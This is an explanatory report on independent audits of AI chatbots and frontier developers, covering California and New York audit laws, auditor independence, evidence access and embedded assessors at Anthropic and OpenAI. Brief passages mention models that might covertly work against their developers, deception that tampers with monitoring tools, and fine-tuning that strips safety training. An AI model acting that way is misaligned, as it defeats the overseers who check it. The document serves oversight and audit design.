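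The market is also likely to be much smaller than Gujarat's, which had hundreds of similar plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms in the experiment. Adam's Law exempts all but the largest operators until 2032, and few firms may be able to audit those. If only three firms are qualified and two already advise the operator, only one is left and the choice can't be random. An auditor would also need time to learn how a complicated product works. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

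Perhaps the largest difference is that the report in Gujarat went to a regulator that regularly punished serious violations, whereas California's attorney general will usually see only the operator's own summary. More honest auditing might therefore change operators' behaviour less than it changed the plants' behaviour in Gujarat.

Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy. Late in the experiment, the researchers sent back-checkers to some plants under the old system. Tentative evidence suggests that auditors who had recently had one of these checks reported more accurately at other plants under that system. An AI regulator could therefore start with surprise back-checks while operators still choose their own auditors.

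### Four ways to choose and pay an auditor

The simplest arrangement is to let the operator choose its auditor, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. This is quick, and the operator can look for a firm that understands its product. The rules can ban financial stakes and fees that depend on the result, but they can't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again. Gujarat's old system failed despite certification, rotation and penalties. A long appointment that the operator can't cancel would help, since the auditor would have less to lose by writing an unfavourable report.

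A state register can exclude people who break the rules and give whistleblowers somewhere to complain, but the operator can still shop around among the registered firms. The 2025 version of California's register would also cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. If fees from 50 registered auditors had to cover all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small group of child psychologists probably couldn't.

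If a regulator assigns the auditor, the operator can't shop around. The regulator then has to know which firms are competent, and its officials might favour some of them. Random assignment prevents favouritism but could give a difficult product to a firm with no experience of similar products. Operators would also have to open sensitive records to a firm they didn't choose, so the regulator would need to check each firm's security first.

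The last option is a common fund that collects money from operators and pays the auditors. This ends direct payment from company to auditor and lets the fund set a fee that covers the work. A flat fee suits textile plants of similar size but would be wrong for two chatbots, one with 100,000 users and the other with 100 million, so somebody has to decide how the fee varies with size. A fund also does little good if each company still picks its own auditor.

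The best design for AI audits probably combines random selection from a list of qualified firms that have no conflicts of interest, payment from a common fund, and back-checks on a sample of the work. None of the US laws and bills below requires this. An operator that wanted a credible audit could come close voluntarily by asking an outside body to choose among qualified bidders, putting the whole fee in escrow at the start, and paying a second firm to repeat a fifth of the factual checks.

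### California's AB 1405 and the first audits under Adam's Law

AB 1405, which creates California's register of AI auditors, is not yet in force. The text that CalMatters reproduces gives no effective date for the statute as a whole, so it takes effect on the usual date, 1 January 2027.

That is just early enough for the shorter version of section 21814, the audit section of Adam's Law, to apply. The condition depends only on when AB 1405 takes effect, so it shouldn't matter that the register doesn't have to open until 2029.

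The longer version, which GovBuddy also reproduces, would have required the auditor to be free from the operator's influence, show that it was competent and follow professional auditing standards. Neither side could have held a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not have depended on the result. The shorter version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 has similar ones. But AB 1405's rules bind only registered auditors, and registration does not become compulsory until 1 January 2029. Chatbots already on the market must have their first audit by the same date, so an unregistered auditor could carry out that audit beforehand without being bound by the rules.

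Suppose the invented operator commissions its audit in spring 2028 and receives the report in November. Its auditor can't have a registration number, because the state starts issuing them in 2029. The Act's definition still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but it doesn't say what independence involves. The operator should write the missing rules into the contract, and anyone who reads an audit from 2028 should ask to see them.

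From 2029, a registered auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't evaluate a control that it designed or ran for the operator. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the operator in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A former engineer on the crisis detector would have to wait a year, but someone from an unrelated team could start immediately.

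The rule on auditors taking jobs with the operator is weaker. Earlier versions of the bill banned an auditor from accepting one within 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only stops individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could deliver a mild report and apply to the operator a few days later.

AB 1405 also improves the audit report by requiring the auditor to disclose any matter within the scope that it didn't assess and any material gap in its evidence or access. Where appropriate, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, although the operator doesn't have to adopt them. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

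Licensed accountants are treated as meeting the independence, competence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. Those standards have well-developed rules on conflicts of interest, but an accounting licence is not evidence that someone can judge a conversation about self-harm.

### SB 813, Virginia and New York

Under California's other new law on auditors, hiring one is voluntary. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate some auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The state then has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria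 for designation. A designated organisation can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as they don't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The Business Software Alliance, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill. In its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for applicants. They would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work or independently validated methods. The association preferred international accreditation and, more generally, argued for companies' own impact assessments over outside audits. Its members have an obvious interest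 in that second argument, but the criticism of the qualifications is fair. A state designation will impress courts and customers whether or not its criteria are strict, so the criteria the state publishes matter a lot.

Virginia has not created a licence for AI auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the question and recommend a licensing law, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

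New York's rules are also only proposals, and the Transparency Coalition doesn't include New York among the states that had enacted auditor laws by late October. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, has the same provisions. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only verifiers accredited by the state, which would assess their expertise in both corporate compliance and AI safety. The state could also bar verifiers' employees from joining a developer for a period afterwards.

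The New York bills are stricter than California's law in two ways. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary of the report, so the company couldn't soften the findings. The verifier would also check whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk matched the verifier's findings.

### The skills a chatbot audit needs

AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it doesn't list them. For the invented operator, a statistician would choose which of the year's twelve million conversations to read and calculate how far the results could be off. For example, 52 late reviews in a random sample of 400 imply a true rate between about 10 and 17 per cent. A machine-learning engineer would confirm that the test copy of the chatbot has the same model, memory and filters as the live one, and find out why the crisis detector missed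 a conversation.

A clinician who treats adolescents could tell a dark joke from a plan and judge whether the chatbot's reply made things worse. Ideally, two clinicians would read the same conversations separately, so the team knows how often they disagree. A child safety specialist would look for other patterns, such as sexual escalation or encouragement to keep secrets from parents, which can occur even when the child shows no sign of mental illness. Someone trained in forensic document review would use messages, drafts and file histories to establish who knew about the weekend delays, and would notice if staff had written a risk assessment in June and dated it March.

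Few existing firms are likely to have all these people. In its 2025 analysis of AB 1405, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered doubts about the young industry by pointing to firms that had developed in response to New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. Experience auditing hiring tools helps with the statistical work but is poor preparation for judging how a chatbot talks to a suicidal fifteen-year-old. An operator will often need a lead firm that brings in outside specialists, who should meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

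ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, partly addresses this problem by setting requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. These bodies must meet the general requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including impartiality, so they can't consult on a management system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, such as how competent the audit team must be and how much time an audit needs. A body that meets the standard should have decent procedures and know something about AI. But the standard is about auditing a company's management system, so meeting it doesn't establish that the body's staff can assess a chatbot's effect on children.

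An operator would learn more about a bidder's competence from a practical test than from a certificate. The operator could give each bidder the same 50 anonymised conversations, including some with problems that outside clinicians had already identified, and compare what the bidders find. The people who take the test should be the ones who will do the audit, since a firm may assign trainees to the audit after sending its best experts to the sales meeting.

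### Signs of a compromised engagement

In Gujarat, the low price of the audits was enough to suggest that something was wrong. The same check works for a chatbot audit. If the plan calls for two clinicians each to read 2,000 conversations, at ten minutes per conversation, the reading will take about 670 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs about $100,000, before anyone has tested the product or interviewed staff. A firm that offers the whole audit for $40,000 will not do that reading.

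Results that repeatedly fall just on the right side of a limit are another warning sign. If the operator promises to review 99 per cent of flagged conversations on time, and successive audits report 99.1, 99.2 and 99.1 per cent, a reader should ask why. The company may simply have hired enough reviewers to meet the target and no more. The same kind of explanation was possible for Gujarat's plants until the back-checks ruled it out.

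The contract should let the operator correct factual errors in a draft, but not approve the conclusions, withhold the last payment until it likes them, or dismiss the auditor before the report is finished. There is also reason to doubt an auditor's independence if it earns much more from advising the operator than from the audit, helped build the controls it is assessing, or has staff who are discussing jobs with the operator.

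SB 813 also directs the state to consider signs such as material misrepresentations in audit reports, inadequate documentation and lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend a designated organisation. Documentation is especially useful to a sceptical reader, because an auditor who really read 2,000 conversations will have notes on each of them. In a few days, a second firm could read 100 of those conversations without seeing the notes and compare its conclusions with the auditor's.

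## Getting access to records, staff communications and systems

In Gujarat, an auditor could take a reading with a probe in a plant's chimney, but most of the evidence in a chatbot audit is on the operator's servers. Even an honest and skilled auditor can judge only what the operator lets it see. Before the work starts, the contract should therefore list what the auditor will get and by when.

The auditor should first ask the operator to stop deleting records, because many companies erase chat messages and logs on a fixed schedule. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, the incident logs held too little of each conversation to explain what had gone wrong, because routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated. If an operator erases staff messages after 90 days and the auditor first contacts it on 1 December, it has already lost those from before September.

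### The FTC's order as a request list

An auditor can adapt its request for information from an existing one. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of companion chatbots and ordered companies that offer them to supply information. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond and mostly covered the period since January 2022. An auditor can't compel answers as the FTC can, so an auditor who uses questions from the order needs the operator to agree in the contract to answer them.

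For each chatbot, the FTC asked which model it uses, who built that model, and how system prompts (standing instructions that come with every conversation), filters and stored memories shape the replies. For each version, it asked which harms the company had looked for, what thresholds it used, and the job title of whoever approved the release. It also asked for monthly counts of complaints by topic and age group, and how many the company had escalated.

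The most useful item may be the list of safety measures the company considered, with its reasons for rejecting any of them. Almost any operator looks careful if the auditor sees only the safeguards it adopted. If the invented operator's managers discussed a weekend shift in May and rejected it as too expensive, the delays resulted from a decision rather than an oversight.

The FTC also requested plans for making chat sessions longer or more frequent, and research on how the product affected users, including A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. It asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of time spent on the product, broken down by age group. An average can hide the heaviest users. At the invented operator, 5,000 teenagers would be above the 95th percentile.

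For most topics, the FTC asked for "Documents sufficient to show" the answer, which lets the company choose them. But it asked for all documents on concerns about harm that employees and contractors had raised. An auditor can divide its own request in the same way. A few well-chosen documents may establish how an age check is supposed to work, but the auditor needs every document on what the staff knew, because the company would be most tempted to leave out the most awkward messages.

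A company official had to swear to the response, and the company had to explain any incomplete answer. An auditor can also ask for a signed statement, which is weak evidence about the product but makes a named person responsible if an answer turns out to be false.

Adam's Law will create some of this evidence. According to the text on GovBuddy, operators that admit children must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. They must do this by 1 January 2028 and every two years after that. They must also document their design decisions about those features and give outsiders a way to report incidents. But the required risk assessment only has to include a summary of the results and a "high-level description" of the methods, so the auditor should also ask for the raw results.

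### What each kind of evidence can prove

The FTC's order covers documents and written answers, but an audit also needs interviews and access to working systems. The table lists the main items. Several checks in its last column adapt control tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | What the team wanted the product to do, including business goals such as longer sessions | Compare the goals with the experiments the team ran |
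| Risk assessments | Which harms the operator foresaw, and when | Look in the file history for text that someone added after the release |
| Test results | How a particular version behaved before release | Repeat a sample of the tests on the same version |
| Incident and complaint files | What the operator learned after release, and how quickly it acted | Follow a complaint from its arrival to the repair |
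| Experiment results | Whether the operator knew that a feature increased use or harm | Ask for abandoned experiments too |
| Launch decisions | Who approved an update, and who objected | Look for releases that went ahead with a safety concern still open |
| Staff messages | Who knew about a problem on a given date | Compare them with the minutes from the same week |
| Interviews | How people do the work in practice, including unwritten rules | Put the same question to a manager and a junior employee |
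| System prompts | What standing instructions the chatbot had | Get the prompt in force on the day of an incident, as well as today's |
| Filters | What the product blocks or flags | Test the chatbot with each filter on and off |
| Model versions | Whether the operator tested the same model that users got | Compare the digital fingerprints of the two files |
| Logs | What the system did, and at what time | Look for gaps and changed settings |

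Auditors need more than one of these sources for most findings. A company might state in its risk assessment for the July update that reviewers open every flagged conversation within 24 hours, and auditors could check the log to see whether they did. If the log showed that nobody worked on Saturdays, neither record would explain why, but auditors could find out in a short interview.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn against relying on high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes. These documents are easy to provide and carry little security risk, but they describe only what a company intends to do. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point using the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of day-to-day operations found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures.

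Documents can be enough for a narrow question, though. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to do dangerous things. METR worked from documentation, without direct testing or access to the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It still made useful recommendations, but its conclusions covered only the method.

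### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs, much as a user can. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and retrain the model itself, including its weights and the internal signals it produces while generating a reply. Grey-box access gives the auditor some of those internals. Documentary access covers material such as source code, training data, design records and internal test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this last kind "outside-the-box" access.

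Casper and colleagues wrote that outside audits of the leading proprietary models had so far relied almost entirely on black-box access and limited documents, which they argued was too little. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs to a chatbot, and the choice of inputs biases the result. An auditor who sees only the final replies also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

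Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics, an auditor with black-box access can compare its replies to conservative and liberal users and hope that the examples are typical. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish the two groups. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to either group. The researchers concede that methods for reading these signals are imperfect.

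White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new examples). Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters most if outsiders could steal the model or retrain it themselves.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that repeated queries are easy to run, produce concrete evidence about the particular system, and carry less risk than deeper access. It also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor queries the product the public uses, with the same memory and filters.

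For an audit under Adam's Law, access to documents is probably more useful than white-box access to the model. Model weights would not help an auditor find out whether a parent switched on the memory or whether anyone read a crisis message on Saturday. Many operators also rent their models from another developer, so they couldn't hand over the weights. The auditor does need to be able to switch filters and memory on and off to find out which part of the product failed.

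Some outside evaluators have had deeper access since 2024. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Anthropic gave METR written answers and interviews for a review of a risk report.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use these differences in access to define a scale for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) specifies how much time auditors get and what they can access, and each level supports conclusions of a different strength.

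| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters on or off, plus a small set of internal records and interviews | The system showed no glaring problems in these tests | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
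| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, past incidents, decision records and interviews across several teams | The company followed its release process in the cases examined, and its own test results hold up when repeated | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, without a break | Full access to all models, continuing access to internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | The company has no significant undisclosed activity of the kinds the auditor tracks | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
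| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The company complies, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very uncertain cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. An operator with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on a $1 million audit.

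An AAL-1 audit of the invented operator might well miss the weekend delays, because at that level the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor would read the escalation logs and probably find the delays. But the scale lists continuing access to internal safety messages only at AAL-3, which also requires a multi-year engagement and full access to every model. A chatbot auditor shouldn't wait for those conditions. It can do roughly what AAL-2 requires and add a targeted search of staff messages, which needs no new technology.

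### What staff messages add

An operator writes its risk assessment knowing that a regulator may read it, but staff write most of their messages for colleagues who need a quick answer. Suppose the operator's June assessment describes its crisis review as prompt, and in the same week a reviewer tells a colleague that 140 conversations are in the queue again and will have to wait until Monday. The message proves that at least two employees knew about the delays in June. If the head of user safety was in the thread, it also proves that a senior manager had been told.

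Messages can also reveal an objection missing from the minutes, or a habit not described in any procedure, such as closing flags unread on Monday morning to clear the backlog. This evidence is both valuable and sensitive because, according to Gomez and colleagues, it may show how teams bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure.

Messages can be misleading, too. An engineer who calls the July update a disaster may have said the same about every update since January. Before relying on a message, the auditor should read the whole thread, ask the sender what they meant, and check the claim against the logs.

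Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to see their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. A company's first audit may therefore find franker messages than its second. This gives auditors good reason to search narrowly and to avoid embarrassing people over remarks unrelated to the audit.

### Searching by date, custodian and term

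A company's staff write too much in a year for auditors to read it all. Auditors can narrow the search by date, custodian (a person whose accounts they search) and search term, as lawyers do.

Events should determine the period that a records request covers. For the weekend delays, the period might run from April, when they first appeared on the dashboard, through the budget meeting where a manager postponed the hiring. For a harmful update, it should run from when someone proposed the change until several weeks after the release, since complaints take time to arrive.

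The custodians should include people who do the work as well as those in charge of it. Here, they might be the head of user safety, two reviewers, the engineer who maintains the crisis detector, the product manager and the finance manager who handled the hiring request. An organisation chart helps in choosing them, but interviews are better because they reveal whom people actually go to with a problem. The auditor should add any shared channels those people use. The FTC's definition of a document is a good model for what else to collect. It includes drafts, chats, linked files, messages in applications such as Slack and Teams, and work-related information on employees' own devices.

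The search terms have to be the words that staff use. In messages to colleagues, people write "backlog", "queue" or "weekend", or use a project's code name, and few write "material deviation". Auditors will find much of this vocabulary by reading a few hundred messages before choosing the terms.

Then the auditor should check what the search terms missed. Suppose the six accounts contain 60,000 messages from the period, and the terms pick out 3,000, of which 450 are relevant. The auditor reads a random 300 of the other 57,000 and finds three more relevant ones. That rate of 1 per cent implies that the search missed about 570 relevant messages and found fewer than half of the total. The estimate is rough, since the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 1,650. Even so, the auditor should use the wording of those three messages to add new terms, then search again.

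### Privilege, privacy and selective production

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. In the United States, a company that shows a privileged message to an outside auditor may lose that protection, and lawyers for a family suing over a death might then obtain the message. A company can therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some of what an auditor asks for.

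But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an awkward conversation doesn't automatically make it privileged. The auditor should ask for a log of each withheld message's date, sender, recipients and general subject, and the reason for withholding it. If the log lists 80 messages about reviewer staffing in June, the auditor knows that people were discussing the problem with lawyers by then, and can look for the facts in the dashboard, the hiring request and interviews.

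Homewood and colleagues count legal privilege as an advantage of hiring a law firm to do the review, because in many jurisdictions it can protect the firm's communications and findings. Privilege may encourage a company to be candid with its reviewer, but it is much less attractive to parents or regulators, who want to know what the reviewer found. A contract for an independent audit should specify which documents the parties intend to disclose, so that the operator can't later claim that the whole report is legal advice.

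Reading work accounts also raises privacy problems, because they contain messages about illnesses, pay disputes and divorces, and the law on reading them differs from country to country. The auditor can reduce the intrusion by reading only messages from the agreed dates and channels, having someone outside the audit team remove personal material, and using job titles instead of names in the report. Work-related information on employees' own phones is harder to get. The FTC could require companies to produce it, but an auditor will usually need the employee's consent. If interviewees mention a private group chat where the safety team settled disagreements, and nobody will share it, the auditor should note in the report that the chat was not available.

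Selective production means handing over only the evidence that suits the company. The simplest protection is for the auditor to run the search itself, or sit beside the administrator who does. Before the search begins, the auditor should also get a daily message count for each custodian (a person whose records are being searched). If a manager who usually sends 60 messages a day sent none in the second week of June, the manager may have been on holiday, deleted the messages or switched to another app.

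### The limits companies impose

Companies often restrict how outsiders handle their most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room", a computer environment that records everything the auditor does and blocks outside networks, the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For the most sensitive items, the auditor would have to work on the company's premises. They also suggest giving general auditors ordinary access to policies and governance records while reserving model weights and security reports for technical specialists.

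These restrictions exist because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and because a companion chatbot's records contain children's private conversations. Homewood and colleagues cite the theft of customer data from the bank Capital One. By their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later exploited it, though they consider such cases unlikely. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have long worked inside nuclear facilities, as proof that outsiders can examine dangerous things safely.

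The restrictions do slow the work. The two clinicians who each had 2,000 conversations to read would need about 42 eight-hour days in the operator's reading room. The contract should allow for that time, or the operator could comply with every request and still delay the audit past its deadline.

A ban on copying can also conflict with California's AB 1405, which requires registered auditors to keep supporting documents for at least ten years. And a second firm can't repeat the checks if the evidence is gone. One solution is for an outside custodian to hold a sealed copy while the auditor keeps each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

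Logging the auditor's activity helps to catch leaks, but the operator can also use the log to work out what the auditor suspects. If the log shows that the auditor spent Tuesday on weekend staffing, the managers can prepare their answers for Wednesday. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. Giving the log to a third party until the audit ends would satisfy both concerns.

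Redaction is easier to manage. The operator can black out trade secrets and personal details, and the auditor can pick redacted pages at random and view the originals on site. If a passage labelled "trade secret" turns out to be a complaint from a parent, the auditor should ask to see the originals of all other pages with that label.

Casper and colleagues describe a way to test the model itself without giving the auditor direct access. The auditor develops its tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the company then runs them on the real ones. The auditor would still have to confirm that the company used the right version.

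### Checking that the records are complete

An auditor can examine every file it receives and still be wrong if the operator held some back. A sample of the supplied files can't include any that were withheld, so the auditor should draw items at random from a list that the operator didn't prepare for the audit, such as the raw inbox for complaints. If the operator has left out 5 per cent of its incident files, a random draw of 60 from the full list has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing files.

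Auditors can also use case numbers to check for missing records. If the incident system numbers its cases from 1 to 640 and the auditor has received 611, the auditor should ask for the other 29. Some may be duplicates or tests, but the operator should be able to show this for each one.

The auditor can also compare the operator's public statements with its records. For example, if the operator's website says that child psychologists reviewed every update, the auditor can ask for the reviews, the invoices and the psychologists' comments, and then contact the psychologists. Adam's Law makes this check easier because the risk assessment must describe any child safety organisation, expert or researcher that the operator consulted about new evaluation methods. If staff at a listed organisation remember only one short phone call, that would be worth including in the audit report.

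Employees may know about records that no search would find. Homewood and colleagues explain that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would gain value from a successful launch. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell the reviewer.

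Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team. If the auditor interviews one of four weekend managers and then asks for a particular spreadsheet, everyone will know who mentioned it. Asking all four the same questions makes the source harder to identify. Staff should be able to report directly to the auditor, without going through the operator's human resources department. A tip isn't itself a finding, but the auditor can use it to identify exactly which file to request.

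For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues add rewards for whistleblowers and compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power to detect models it hasn't disclosed. Compute accounting is useful for a frontier developer but would add little to an audit of a small operator that rents its model.

### Wording a conclusion when the operator refuses access

When an operator refuses a request, the auditor has to decide what it can still conclude. The audit report should state what the auditor asked for and when, what reason the operator gave, and what other evidence the auditor used. It should also state which conclusions each refusal affects.

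If the gap is narrow, the auditor can give its conclusion with an exception. For the invented operator, it might write: "Reviewers opened 87 per cent of the sampled conversations within 24 hours. We could not determine when senior managers learned of the delays, because the operator withheld the messages of two managers." The finding about the delays is based on the log, so the refusal doesn't weaken it.

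If the operator withholds the log itself and nothing else can replace it, the auditor should say that it reached no conclusion on whether reviewers met the limit. Writing that nothing had come to its attention would be misleading. Gomez and colleagues recommend giving only limited assurance where a company can't provide technical access, and explaining how the gap affects the conclusions. That is reasonable only if the auditor has some other evidence on the point.

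Brundage and colleagues would go further. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite accounting standards as precedents, although under those standards an auditor who lacks evidence normally gives a qualified opinion or declines to give an opinion, without concluding that the accounts are wrong.

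An adverse inference seems fair when the operator holds the only copy of a record, has refused both a clean room and redaction, and gives no legal reason for refusing. The auditor should still keep the inference separate from the facts, for example by writing, "The operator has not shown that it met this requirement, and it refused every arrangement under which we could have checked." This sentence belongs beside the conclusion on that requirement, because the operator could easily leave an appendix on access out of its summary for the attorney general.

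## What assessors working inside AI companies could see and publish

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work on their premises instead of only sending them files. These assessors have continuing access that is, in principle, close to an employee's. They mostly study whether advanced models could escape human control and don't audit chatbots for teenagers, but their agreements are a useful record of what a company will let an outsider see and publish.

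Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this kind of access in September 2026. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in response, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Access to internal records can settle questions of fact. In August, for example, METR staff used OpenAI's internal transcripts to establish what its AI agents had done in a security incident (MINT Research, *Agent Risks and Oversight*, 2026).

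### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic and publish their own results, under an arrangement described in the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. It also gave the team equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited publication rights.

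OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two groups' terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
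|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The risks of the company's models, including whether AI is speeding up its research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Duration | Continuing. One assessment took 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
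| Pay | None for the 11-week assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | METR publishes its own reports | Two reports | A report on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions. In the 11-week assessment, it could redact any non-public information. | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information |

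METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An auditor under California's rules would have to ask whether a relationship like that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

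OpenAI's terms limit conversations with staff more tightly than an auditor should accept. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to come forward on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Brundage and colleagues include ongoing access to such messages only in the top two of their four AI Assurance Levels, so leaving them out of a pilot isn't unusual. But it deprives assessors of the best evidence of who knew what.

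OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal company statements about things they learn informally. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

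At the invented operator, this rule would have little effect on the finding that reviewers opened 13 per cent of crisis conversations late, because the auditor could prove it from the log. But if two employees told the auditor that a manager had turned down a weekend shift to save money, and nobody had written that down, the auditor could publish the reason only if the operator agreed to confirm it.

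Transluce acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor of a chatbot could easily adopt the same disclosure clause.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

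METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results of the 11-week assessment. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than outsiders expect.

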